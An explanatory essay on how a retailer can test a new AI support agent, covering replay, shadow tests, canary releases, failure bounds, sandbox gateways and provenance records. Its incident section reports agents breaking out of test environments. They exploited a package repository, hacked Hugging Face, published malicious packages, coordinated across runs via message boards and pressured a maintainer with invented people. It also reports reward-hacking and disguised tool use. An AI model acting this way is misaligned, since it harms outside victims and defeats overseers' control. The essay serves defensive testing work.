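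Majors adds that every release is a unique combination of code, other software and environment. The first hours of any release are therefore a test, even if nobody planned it. If the retailer moves all its customers to the new agent on Monday morning, it runs that test on all of them at once. Supporters of live testing would rather start with 1% of customers.

Advocates of testing on live traffic don't want to drop the earlier tests. Majors (2018), in *YES, I test in production. And so should you*, warns engineers not to use live testing as an excuse to skimp on them. According to the abstract of a related QCon talk, *Yes, I Test In Production (And So Do You)*, engineers can rule out some faults before release, but only the ones they already suspect. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, says that test environments never match production exactly, so some defects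 will get through. It also says that most incidents at Google begin with a release of new code or configuration.

AI companies have their own reasons to test on live traffic. Microsoft warns that an agent can become less accurate even if its code doesn't change, because new requests from users expose gaps in it. When serving faults made Claude worse in 2025, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting (quoted in Willison, 2025). Code review may also be catching fewer problems than it used to. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which changes merged without review rose by 31.3%.

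### Drawing a workload from production

Live traffic is also the best source of tasks for the sandbox. Lecture slides from RIT, a US university, describe the usual starting point, an "operational profile", which lists what users do with a system and how often. The slides recommend concentrating on the most frequent operations and the most critical ones. For the retailer these are different requests, since customers ask about parcels all day but rarely claim a large refund.

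A plain random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about ten large refunds if they make up 1% of traffic. The retailer can instead sample each type of request separately, take extra cases of the rare and costly type, and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the results look like this:

| Request type | Share of live traffic | Test runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and parcel questions | 70% | 400 | 4 | 1% |
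| Returns and small refunds | 29% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Refunds over £200 | 1% | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The new version failed 32 of 1,000 runs, or 3.2%, but this overstates the live failure rate because large refunds make up a bigger share of the test than of live traffic. Weighting each request type by its share of live traffic gives 0.70 × 1% + 0.29 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.4%. The retailer should weigh cost separately. If a failed large refund costs £300 and any other failure costs £20, large refunds cause only 7% of the failures but more than half of the losses.

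*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes more elaborate versions of this method. One uses the failures so far to shift the remaining runs towards the types that need them most.

Within each type, the retailer has to choose requests at random rather than use the conversations that customers complained about, even though someone has already read those. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates the effect of such a choice with conversations that users had graded themselves. It samples rejected responses about twice as often as the others, then calculates satisfaction as if the sample were random. With more data, the error remained while the 95% intervals narrowed, so they contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Complaints make a good separate set of hard cases, but the retailer can't use them to estimate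 how often the agent fails.

The sample also goes out of date. Customers ask about different things in December than in June, and a new returns policy suddenly changes their questions. The retailer could draw a new sample every week, mask the personal data, and keep last December's requests for testing before the next Christmas rush.

### Predicting behaviour by replaying conversations

Recorded requests can also help to predict how a new model will behave after release. OpenAI's researchers tested this on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

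1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Delete the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model count each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the rates as a forecast.
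5. After the release, count again on live conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The company's usual method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only nine of them. Across three releases, the live rates for these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the usual method in seven. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the others in hindsight.

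However, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as replay, because many rates barely changed. Some of the replay forecasts were also badly wrong. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, but the live rate was 35.2. Replies that encourage emotional dependence came to 32.1 per 100,000, about three times the forecast.

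To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Any difference that remained had to come from the test set-up, which explained the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This supports only half of Majors's argument. The test environment did differ from production in ways that mattered, even though the same company ran both. But earlier traffic was a fair guide to later traffic, at least for chat models that didn't differ much from one another.

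An agent is harder to replay because it takes actions. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools. The simulator can use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only connections to outside services. OpenAI then tested whether a judge model could tell real runs from simulated ones. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

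OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on 54,218 replayed coding tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. However, flags for searching for credentials became more common, which the total alone does not show. In 9.6% of the replays, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

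The retailer can try this without OpenAI's resources. Macha, which sells support agents, offers to replay a customer's past tickets with the write tools disabled and have an AI judge score each one.

### Shadow tests

A shadow test runs the new version on live requests instead of recorded ones, while the old version continues to serve customers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulation and replay and before any live release.

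If the system being tested is an agent that can take actions, every tool with write access must record the proposed action instead of carrying it out. When the new version requests the £40 refund for the missing lamp, the refund tool saves the order number and amount, pays nothing, and returns a message that the refund went through. The agent then writes an email, which the email tool saves without sending.

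Everything after the refund request therefore depends on an assumed outcome. If the payment system would have rejected the refund because the customer's card had expired, the test doesn't show how the agent would have responded. The customer's next message is also a problem, because it replies to the old version. The retailer can reduce these problems by restarting the new version at each customer message, with the real conversation up to that point, and judging each proposal separately. But then the retailer never sees the new version handle a whole conversation by itself.

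Timing can also mislead the testers. The old version actually refunds the £40. If the new version looks up the order a few seconds later, it finds the lamp already refunded and correctly doesn't pay again, which looks like a missed refund. The new version therefore needs a copy of the order as it stood when the message arrived. The engineering blog negiadventures lists other things often missing from copied requests, such as the documents the live system had retrieved and the settings that were on at the time.

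Shadow tests can even affect the live service. The tracking queries from the old and new versions could together exceed the courier's limit and get the retailer blocked. Google warns that if the two versions share a cache, each may find answers the other has just stored, which makes the speed measurements unreliable. The retailer can avoid both problems by copying only some of the requests and giving the new version its own cache.

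When the old and new versions' proposals differ, the old version isn't necessarily right. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing the new version with the written policy as well as with the old version's behaviour. People then need to read only the cases where the versions disagree or a proposal breaks the policy, plus a few others in case both versions make the same mistake.

A shadow test can find an obvious fault quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that monitors a live agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first run in shadow mode, the program raised a false alarm over star ratings, which repeat for good reasons. The alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed the fault the same day, and the program raised no alarms for the next 26 days.

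### Canary releases

A canary release makes an exception to the rule that nothing under test may write to production. The new version issues real refunds and sends real emails to a small share of customers, and some of those refunds and emails will be wrong.

Macha gives a typical series of traffic shares: 1%, 5%, 25%, 50% and 100%, with a pause at each step to check the results. Google illustrates the benefit of a small share with the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. At a 5% share, it raises the failure rate of the whole service by only one percentage point. An increase that small can easily be mistaken for ordinary variation, so the retailer has to measure each version separately.

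The retailer should also compare the two versions over the same period. Google considers it risky to compare results from before and after a release, because so much else changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next. arc42, a site on software quality, recommends a comparison group as large as the canary group. It also warns against moving a user between versions partway through a task, so the retailer should keep each customer on one version.

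The retailer should write its stopping rules before the release, while nobody has a stake in the result. They might be:

- Withdraw the new version after a single double refund, or a single message that reveals another customer's details.
- Withdraw it if its refund rate or complaint rate differs from the old version's by more than an agreed margin.
- Withdraw it if more than 2% of its conversations fail, even if the old version is doing just as badly. The two share databases and other systems, so a bad release can harm both.

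Checking a release repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose software compares the versions every hour, each time on new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per check. A harmless release would then have a 71% chance of setting off at least one alarm in the first day. Sequential testing sets a stricter limit for each check, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole release stays at 5%. Netflix has used it for canary releases, according to LoadFocus (2025), a vendor of testing tools.

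Rolling back is quick if the old version is still running, because engineers only have to change where the traffic goes. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* (2026) describes a product that applies a changed setting in under 200 milliseconds. Noticing the fault in time is harder, and arc42 suggests rehearsing this by releasing a version with a deliberate 5% error rate and checking that the software withdraws it before its share of traffic grows. The retailer should rehearse on invented customers and include conversations that are halfway through a refund when the old version takes over.

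Canary releases are routine in ordinary software. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that their company, CloudKitchens, uses them for over 80% of its service releases. The support agent needs longer canary releases than most web services do, because a broken web page is noticeable at once, while a customer who received the wrong refund may not notice until the bank statement arrives.

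### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the new version completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%.

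| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

So 300 clean runs are compatible with 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

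The bound holds only if the runs are independent, and the retailer learns less from ten runs on each of 30 tasks than from 300 different tasks. The runs must also be representative of live traffic, so a test with a higher share of large refunds needs a separate bound for each type of request. All the runs must use the same version, so the count restarts from zero if the retailer adds a line to the prompt.

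Finally, the bound holds only if someone notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Williams and colleagues allow for missed failures by assuming that their audit reliably finds a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurs at least ten times. They also allow for as many as ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds with a frequency above roughly 0.003%, or 20/*n*.

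*Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports 26 days without a false alarm, but this is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Even if the days were independent, the result would be compatible with a false alarm on one day in nine.

This arithmetic is a good argument for using live traffic, but mainly in shadow tests. A shadow test on all 100,000 daily requests would collect 30,000 runs in about seven hours, although it should last at least a week to cover the weekend. A canary release with 1% of the traffic would need 30 days to collect as many. If the new version failed once in 10,000 requests, about three customers would get a failure in that time.

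For very rare failures, testers can concentrate on the requests most likely to cause them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that failures cluster in certain kinds of input, and uses this to estimate the overall rate with fewer runs. If a kind of request is 50 times as common in the test as in live traffic, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that such reweighting can only count failures that turn up in the sample. If testers concentrate on the wrong requests, the estimate will be too low. Mixing in some ordinary requests, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does, is safer.

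### Who bears the risk

Customers in a canary release take a risk they probably don't know about. Supporters answer that a full release would expose everyone to the same risk. This is a good answer if the retailer was going to release the new version anyway, but a weaker one if being able to roll back quickly leads the retailer to release versions it would otherwise have tested for another month. Starting with employees or volunteers avoids the consent problem, but they don't behave like ordinary customers, so the results are less representative.

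Companies often find faults after release. TechRadar's *Many firms are already having to roll back AI customer service tools* reports a survey in which 74% of organisations had rolled back or shut down at least one customer-facing AI agent. Sinch, which ran the survey and sells communications software, sees this as a sign of good monitoring. It may be, but customers were already using the agents by then.

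Refunds and emails are a harder problem because rolling back the software doesn't recover money or unsend a message. Google's calculation of the risk covers only failed requests and, according to a footnote, leaves out incidents such as data leaks. If the new version sends Maria Lopez's address to a stranger, keeping 99% of customers on the old version doesn't reduce the harm to her.

The retailer can make some of these actions reversible. It could hold each refund from the new version for an hour before paying it, much as Railway now delays deletions. With only 1,000 canary requests a day, employees could also review every refund and email before it goes out. They should record every rejection as a failure of the new version, or their corrections will make it look better than it is. Employees can review everything at 1% of traffic but not at 50%, so the retailer will eventually have to let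 the agent act without approval.

Some harms develop too slowly for any canary release to detect. A new version that is slightly curt may pass every check for two weeks and still lose the retailer customers over the following year. The retailer can keep a few per cent of customers on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved, and compare how many in each group still shop there. This costs money, because engineers have to maintain two versions, and it only works for harms that the retailer thinks to measure. A chatbot company has a harder task, because counting the replies that encourage emotional dependence in a week of conversations doesn't show how the people who received them are doing a year later.

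## Does one permitted connection defeat the isolation?

Supporters of the sealed sandbox would say that one permitted connection will eventually defeat the isolation, because a single unknown flaw is enough. Those who favor controlled access would reply that it depends on the connection, and that a gateway forwarding only one kind of tracking query gives an agent very little to exploit.

Until July 2026 neither side had much evidence. Then, within three weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta each disclosed that agents had acted on real systems during tests, and a security company reported that a Chinese model had reached the internet during another test. Agents broke through a permitted connection at only one of these organisations, but press reports tended to call most of these incidents escapes, which hides that difference.

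| Tests | Outside access the testers intended | How agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | An internal package repository | They exploited flaws in the repository |
| Tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models in environments built by Irregular, a security testing company | None | A connection was open by mistake |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | None | A connection was open by mistake |
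| AISI's hacking tests | The open internet | AISI had allowed it |

### OpenAI's package repository

Many tasks in OpenAI's research environment need software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its engineers didn't want the agents' containers to contact public package sites, so they ran an internal repository on JFrog's Artifactory. The containers could install packages from it, and many could reach little else. But the repository could request material from the internet. Many runs also shared a credential that let them store files there as well as read them.

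The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not open. It tried to make the repository fetch outside material, which failed but left a stray file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and stored a note in the repository asking for it. Agents in other runs found notes like this and added their own, so the repository became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the repository, partly by using information from the board. A team inside OpenAI noticed the board and some disallowed internet access at about the same time.

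ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, agents combined the shared credential with a newly discovered flaw and made themselves administrators of the repository. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic took the repository offline.

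OpenAI then did much of what a supporter of controlled access would recommend. On 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the repository, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The shared credential therefore helps explain the June break-in but not the one that led to Hugging Face.

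Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks, exploiting flaws in its systems and using credentials that its users had exposed publicly. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff back to ExploitGym. On 20 July, more than three weeks after the June alert, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the release notes for the repaired version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities.

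The events of 9 July strongly support the sealed view. An agent defeated the host isolation, gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got out through the repository, which was a permitted service. OpenAI's repair of the known flaws had delayed the escape by about a day.

Even so, the incident is evidence about a particular kind of connection. The repository was a large program with many features, including fetching things from the internet and storing text that other runs could read. It also gave agents a way into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to get from the repository's container to the machine running it, and from there to connected systems.

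The same flaws need not have given agents access to Hugging Face if engineers had filled the mirror in advance and kept it on a machine with no route to anywhere else. The retailer's gateway is narrower still, because it forwards one kind of request to one host. The retailer should check what else each permitted service can reach and whether one run can leave something there for another to find. Both are much less of a concern with a courier's status page than with a code-hosting site.

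### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, across three incidents. All six runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

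In one exercise, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords, without needing sophisticated attacks.

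Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its July search had missed. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The environment came from the same partner and was also online by mistake. About six months therefore passed between the earliest known incident and the discovery of the fault.

Irregular's mistake affected other companies too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise, again because the fictional target had the same name as the real one. Two days later, Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026). According to a Reuters report in The News, Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service, and Irregular described the cause as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The report also cites an account by The Information, a technology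 news site, that the model had altered the other company's internal systems.

In these tests the agents had no network boundary to overcome. The only instruction to stay off the internet was in the prompt, which falsely said they were offline. That false statement may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat every machine it finds as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic relied on this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

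It has since withdrawn its stronger claims about what the models believed. Researchers edited the original transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then re-ran Mythos 5 from points within it. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An accurate prompt would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but done little for Mythos 5, and testers can't know in advance how a model will respond.

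The Moonshot case has the same cause but did no harm to outsiders. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that while Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills, the model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answers. Frontier ran the test itself using AISI's free Inspect software, although The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* describes the incident as an escape from a British government sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* attributes the gap to the network settings, but Forkast reports that the technical cause is in dispute. A custom configuration can override Inspect's closed network, so an open connection does not necessarily mean the software is flawed.

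These cases are a problem for supporters of sealing. The sandboxes were all supposed to be sealed, yet each one leaked without an attack on its boundary. A closed network is easy to check, but this helps only if someone checks it. Supporters can fairly answer that a setting failed in each case and that a real air gap would have prevented all of these incidents. But most teams will have to rely on settings rather than an air gap, because they rent their model and run their tests in someone else's data centre.

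A gateway might have exposed the mistake sooner, because it logs unexpected requests. Anthropic lists a closer look at the network logs among the things that could have revealed the fault. But the gateway would help only if all traffic had to pass through it, which an engineer also has to check.

### AISI's open internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and such an attacker can download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, which the agents had to break into. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

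In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after a comparable warning in June.

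No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to. An agent that already has internet access has little reason to. The boundary that failed, between the simulated networks and the rest of the world, existed only in the instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks were in scope and listed several systems that were not, but included no rules for how the agents could use the internet.

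Open access also let separate runs communicate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with accounts and files they could reuse. Later agents found these. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's model had left in public. GitHub played the same role as the package repository had at OpenAI, even though AISI ran each agent in its own virtual machine.

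The AISI case is therefore a strong argument against open access but provides little evidence about a gateway. The agents needed the internet to download tools. A gateway that allowed only downloads from a short list of hosts would have blocked most of the harmful actions AISI describes, which involved creating accounts, posting messages or uploading files. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

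### Tasks that agents could not solve

A sandbox boundary matters more when the agent has a reason to test it, and many of these agents had such a reason. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) went unsolved in every attempt that OpenAI examined. ExploitGym's developers had said that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

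Some of this may be due more to the time agents spent on the tasks than to the tasks being impossible. Agents worked longest on the tasks they couldn't solve, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Training had also taught the model to look for ways around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page it was using had no way to do that. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run.

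The other incidents fit the pattern only partly. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules, but in others the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when a model couldn't reach its simulated target, and the fourth began after a model had tried to abandon the task and couldn't. Kimi K3 seems to have taken the answers simply because they were available.

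Anthropic has since tested the cause more directly, with a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models' output always correctly identified the environment as a simulation before they acted, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Newer models are not always safer. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

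Testers can remove part of the problem by checking that each task has a solution under the restrictions in force, and by letting the agent report that it is stuck without marking this as a failure. The retailer can easily do both, since it knows what should happen to a missing lamp. Laboratories can't always do both, because tests of the limits of a model's ability have to include tasks that nobody has yet seen a model solve, and those tests therefore need the strongest boundary.

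### What the testers changed

OpenAI first sealed its research sandboxes almost completely. It blocked ExploitGym, denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes, moved them into microVMs and removed the package repository from that environment. In the longer term, it plans to run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. If one layer has a wrong setting or a flaw, the other should still be in place.

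Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI no longer lets high-risk work reach the internet directly or through another service, but it still allows a cached internet service where a particular workflow needs one. This new service will need as much scrutiny as the repository should have had.

OpenAI also now expects on-call staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe warning is a false alarm. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run would probably have stopped on 27 June. The rule may matter as much as the network changes, because the agents needed weeks to get from the first notes to Hugging Face, and OpenAI had warnings during that time.

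AISI is also tightening its controls, though it started with more open access. It is adding fine-grained network controls to its hacking exercises, and its evaluators, who used to have internet access by default, now have to justify it each time. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. On 1 October 2026 AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Anthropic, whose incidents all arose in a partner's environment, has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

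The US government's advice followed on 16 October, when its standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and its cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

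The agencies favor controlled access. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists their main network recommendations as a strict allowlist, a monitored gateway for all necessary traffic, and single-use machines where possible. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should build their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes and flaws in them, which means planning for a permitted connection to fail.

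Several of the practices address faults in the summer's incidents. Operators should attack their own controls before relying on them, which would have exposed Irregular's open connection. They should plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes where it shouldn't. They should have a policy for shutting agents down that covers failures of a control or the monitoring. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the allowlist, the logs and the shutdown switch all work. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the repository it used lasted about a day.

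Parnes (2026), a security company executive, argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave the victims exposed. The incidents lend this some support. Hugging Face discovered its break-in without any warning from OpenAI, and the two victims that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed theirs. Under the practices, operators should coordinate with affected parties, but they can't do so about incidents they haven't noticed.

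### From hacking tests to ordinary changes

Nearly all the serious harm came from tests of hacking ability, in which the testers had told the models to break into something and had switched off the filters that block such behaviour in normal service. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The support agent is very unlikely to look for a flaw in the gateway, and its few narrow tools give it almost no way to exploit one. OpenAI found that its ordinary production safeguards greatly reduce attacks of this kind.

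The incidents are still relevant. OpenAI's trouble in May began with a spreadsheet task that had nothing to do with hacking, and an unavailable file is one of the most common faults in any test environment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also doing routine work. A coding agent with a command line resembles these cases much more than the support agent does, so a retailer testing a coding agent should use the stricter sandbox.

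Mistakes in the set-up carry over completely, because they don't depend on the model. If an engineer leaves a connection open in a refund test, the agent will probably email a real customer or read live data without anyone noticing. An open connection can also distort the results, as the Moonshot case shows. A model that finds the answers online gets a better score than it deserves, so the retailer might choose the worse of two versions because it was better at finding the open connection.

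The official definition of an incident applies less well to the retailer. NIST, NSA and CISA count only "uninstructed" actions, and they treat an action as instructed if an attacker told the agent to take it. If the support agent refunds a stranger because of a hostile message, they don't class the refund as a control incident. A shop is probably more likely to lose money this way than through uninstructed actions, so the retailer should investigate such refunds just as seriously.

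### What would settle the question

The incidents can't show how often a permitted connection fails, because companies report the failures and hardly anyone counts the gateways that held. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 don't provide a rate either, because it isn't clear how many of those runs had a working connection. AISI has reported no similar behaviour in its other evaluations, which used tighter network controls. This is mildly encouraging, but AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published the incident report.

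A direct experiment would give the same capable agents the same tasks, some of them unsolvable, in four kinds of sandbox. The first would have no connection, the second a gateway that forwards a single kind of read-only request, the third a package mirror that engineers had filled in advance, and the fourth a repository that fetches from outside, like OpenAI's. All four would sit inside a second, closed network containing an imitation of the internet, so that an agent that got out of its sandbox would harm nobody. AISI's benchmark SandboxEscapeBench already measures safely whether agents can break out of containers, and the same approach could work for gateways.

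If agents took over the narrow gateway about as often as the repository, the sealed view would be right, and the retailer should simulate its courier. If they regularly took over the repository but hardly ever the gateway, the number of connections would matter less than what each one leads to.

Testers would need to interpret a long series of runs without an escape carefully, because the usual bound on the failure rate assumes independent runs. OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so a single discovery could lead to an escape in every later run. The experiment should therefore let agents pass on discoveries, and testers should repeat it for each new generation of models.

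Testers can partly answer this question by assuming that the gateway has failed, giving an agent or a hired attacker full control of it, and seeing what that agent or attacker can reach. At OpenAI in July, whoever controlled the repository could reach the whole internet and much of the company's research network. If someone who controls the retailer's gateway can reach only the courier, with a key that can only read parcel statuses, the tracking query doesn't defeat the isolation even when the gateway fails. The retailer can run this test before it lets the new agent make its first query.

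## How much of a test run has to be recorded?

Anthropic could search 141,006 old test runs for break-ins because it had kept records of those runs. Testers disagree about how much a record has to contain. Some would record everything, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, while others would record only selected events, because complete records are expensive, slow to search and full of personal data.

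People who want to record everything point to the number of parts that can go wrong. According to a September 2026 evaluation of *NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder for agent runs, an agent's model, prompts, tools, documents and machine all change independently. Any of them could have caused a wrong output, and a record of one can't rule out the others. Engineers also can't count on running the agent again to collect a detail they missed because, as Chawla and Koul note, a second run rarely follows the same course.

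A bug in Anthropic's coding agent kept clearing the agent's old reasoning after a session had gone idle. A log of requests and final answers would have shown that the agent was getting worse, but finding the cause would have required a record of the text the model received at each turn.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared vocabulary for software that monitors calls to AI models, advises the opposite default: recording tools should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user asks for them. Its reasons are storage costs, privacy rules, and the need to control access to customers' data separately from operational data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a task with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a record that is slow to search. It suggests full records for high-risk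 actions and summaries for the rest. The retailer might then keep every detail of a refund, but only a line or two about a question on opening hours.

### The lamp refund in PROV

A useful record links its contents as well as listing them. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such links. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

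- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message, a file or a database row.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A model call is one example.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program, so the retailer is an agent in this sense too.

An entity has fixed aspects, so a change to one of them produces a new entity. If a refund alters the order's row in the database, the row before and the row after are two entities. Seven core relations connect the three types.

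| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity. |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity. |
| wasInformedBy | An activity used something that another activity produced. |
| wasDerivedFrom | An earlier entity affected the content of a later one. |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity. |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent bears responsibility for an activity, and may have followed a plan. |
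| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted with another agent's authority. |

Here are the main records for the lamp refund in W3C's notation, without the file header, the first two model calls, the tracking query or the email.

```
entity(run:message)
entity(run:prompt-v12, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
entity(run:order-row)
entity(run:order-reply)
entity(run:tracking-reply)
entity(run:refund-request)
entity(run:refund-row)

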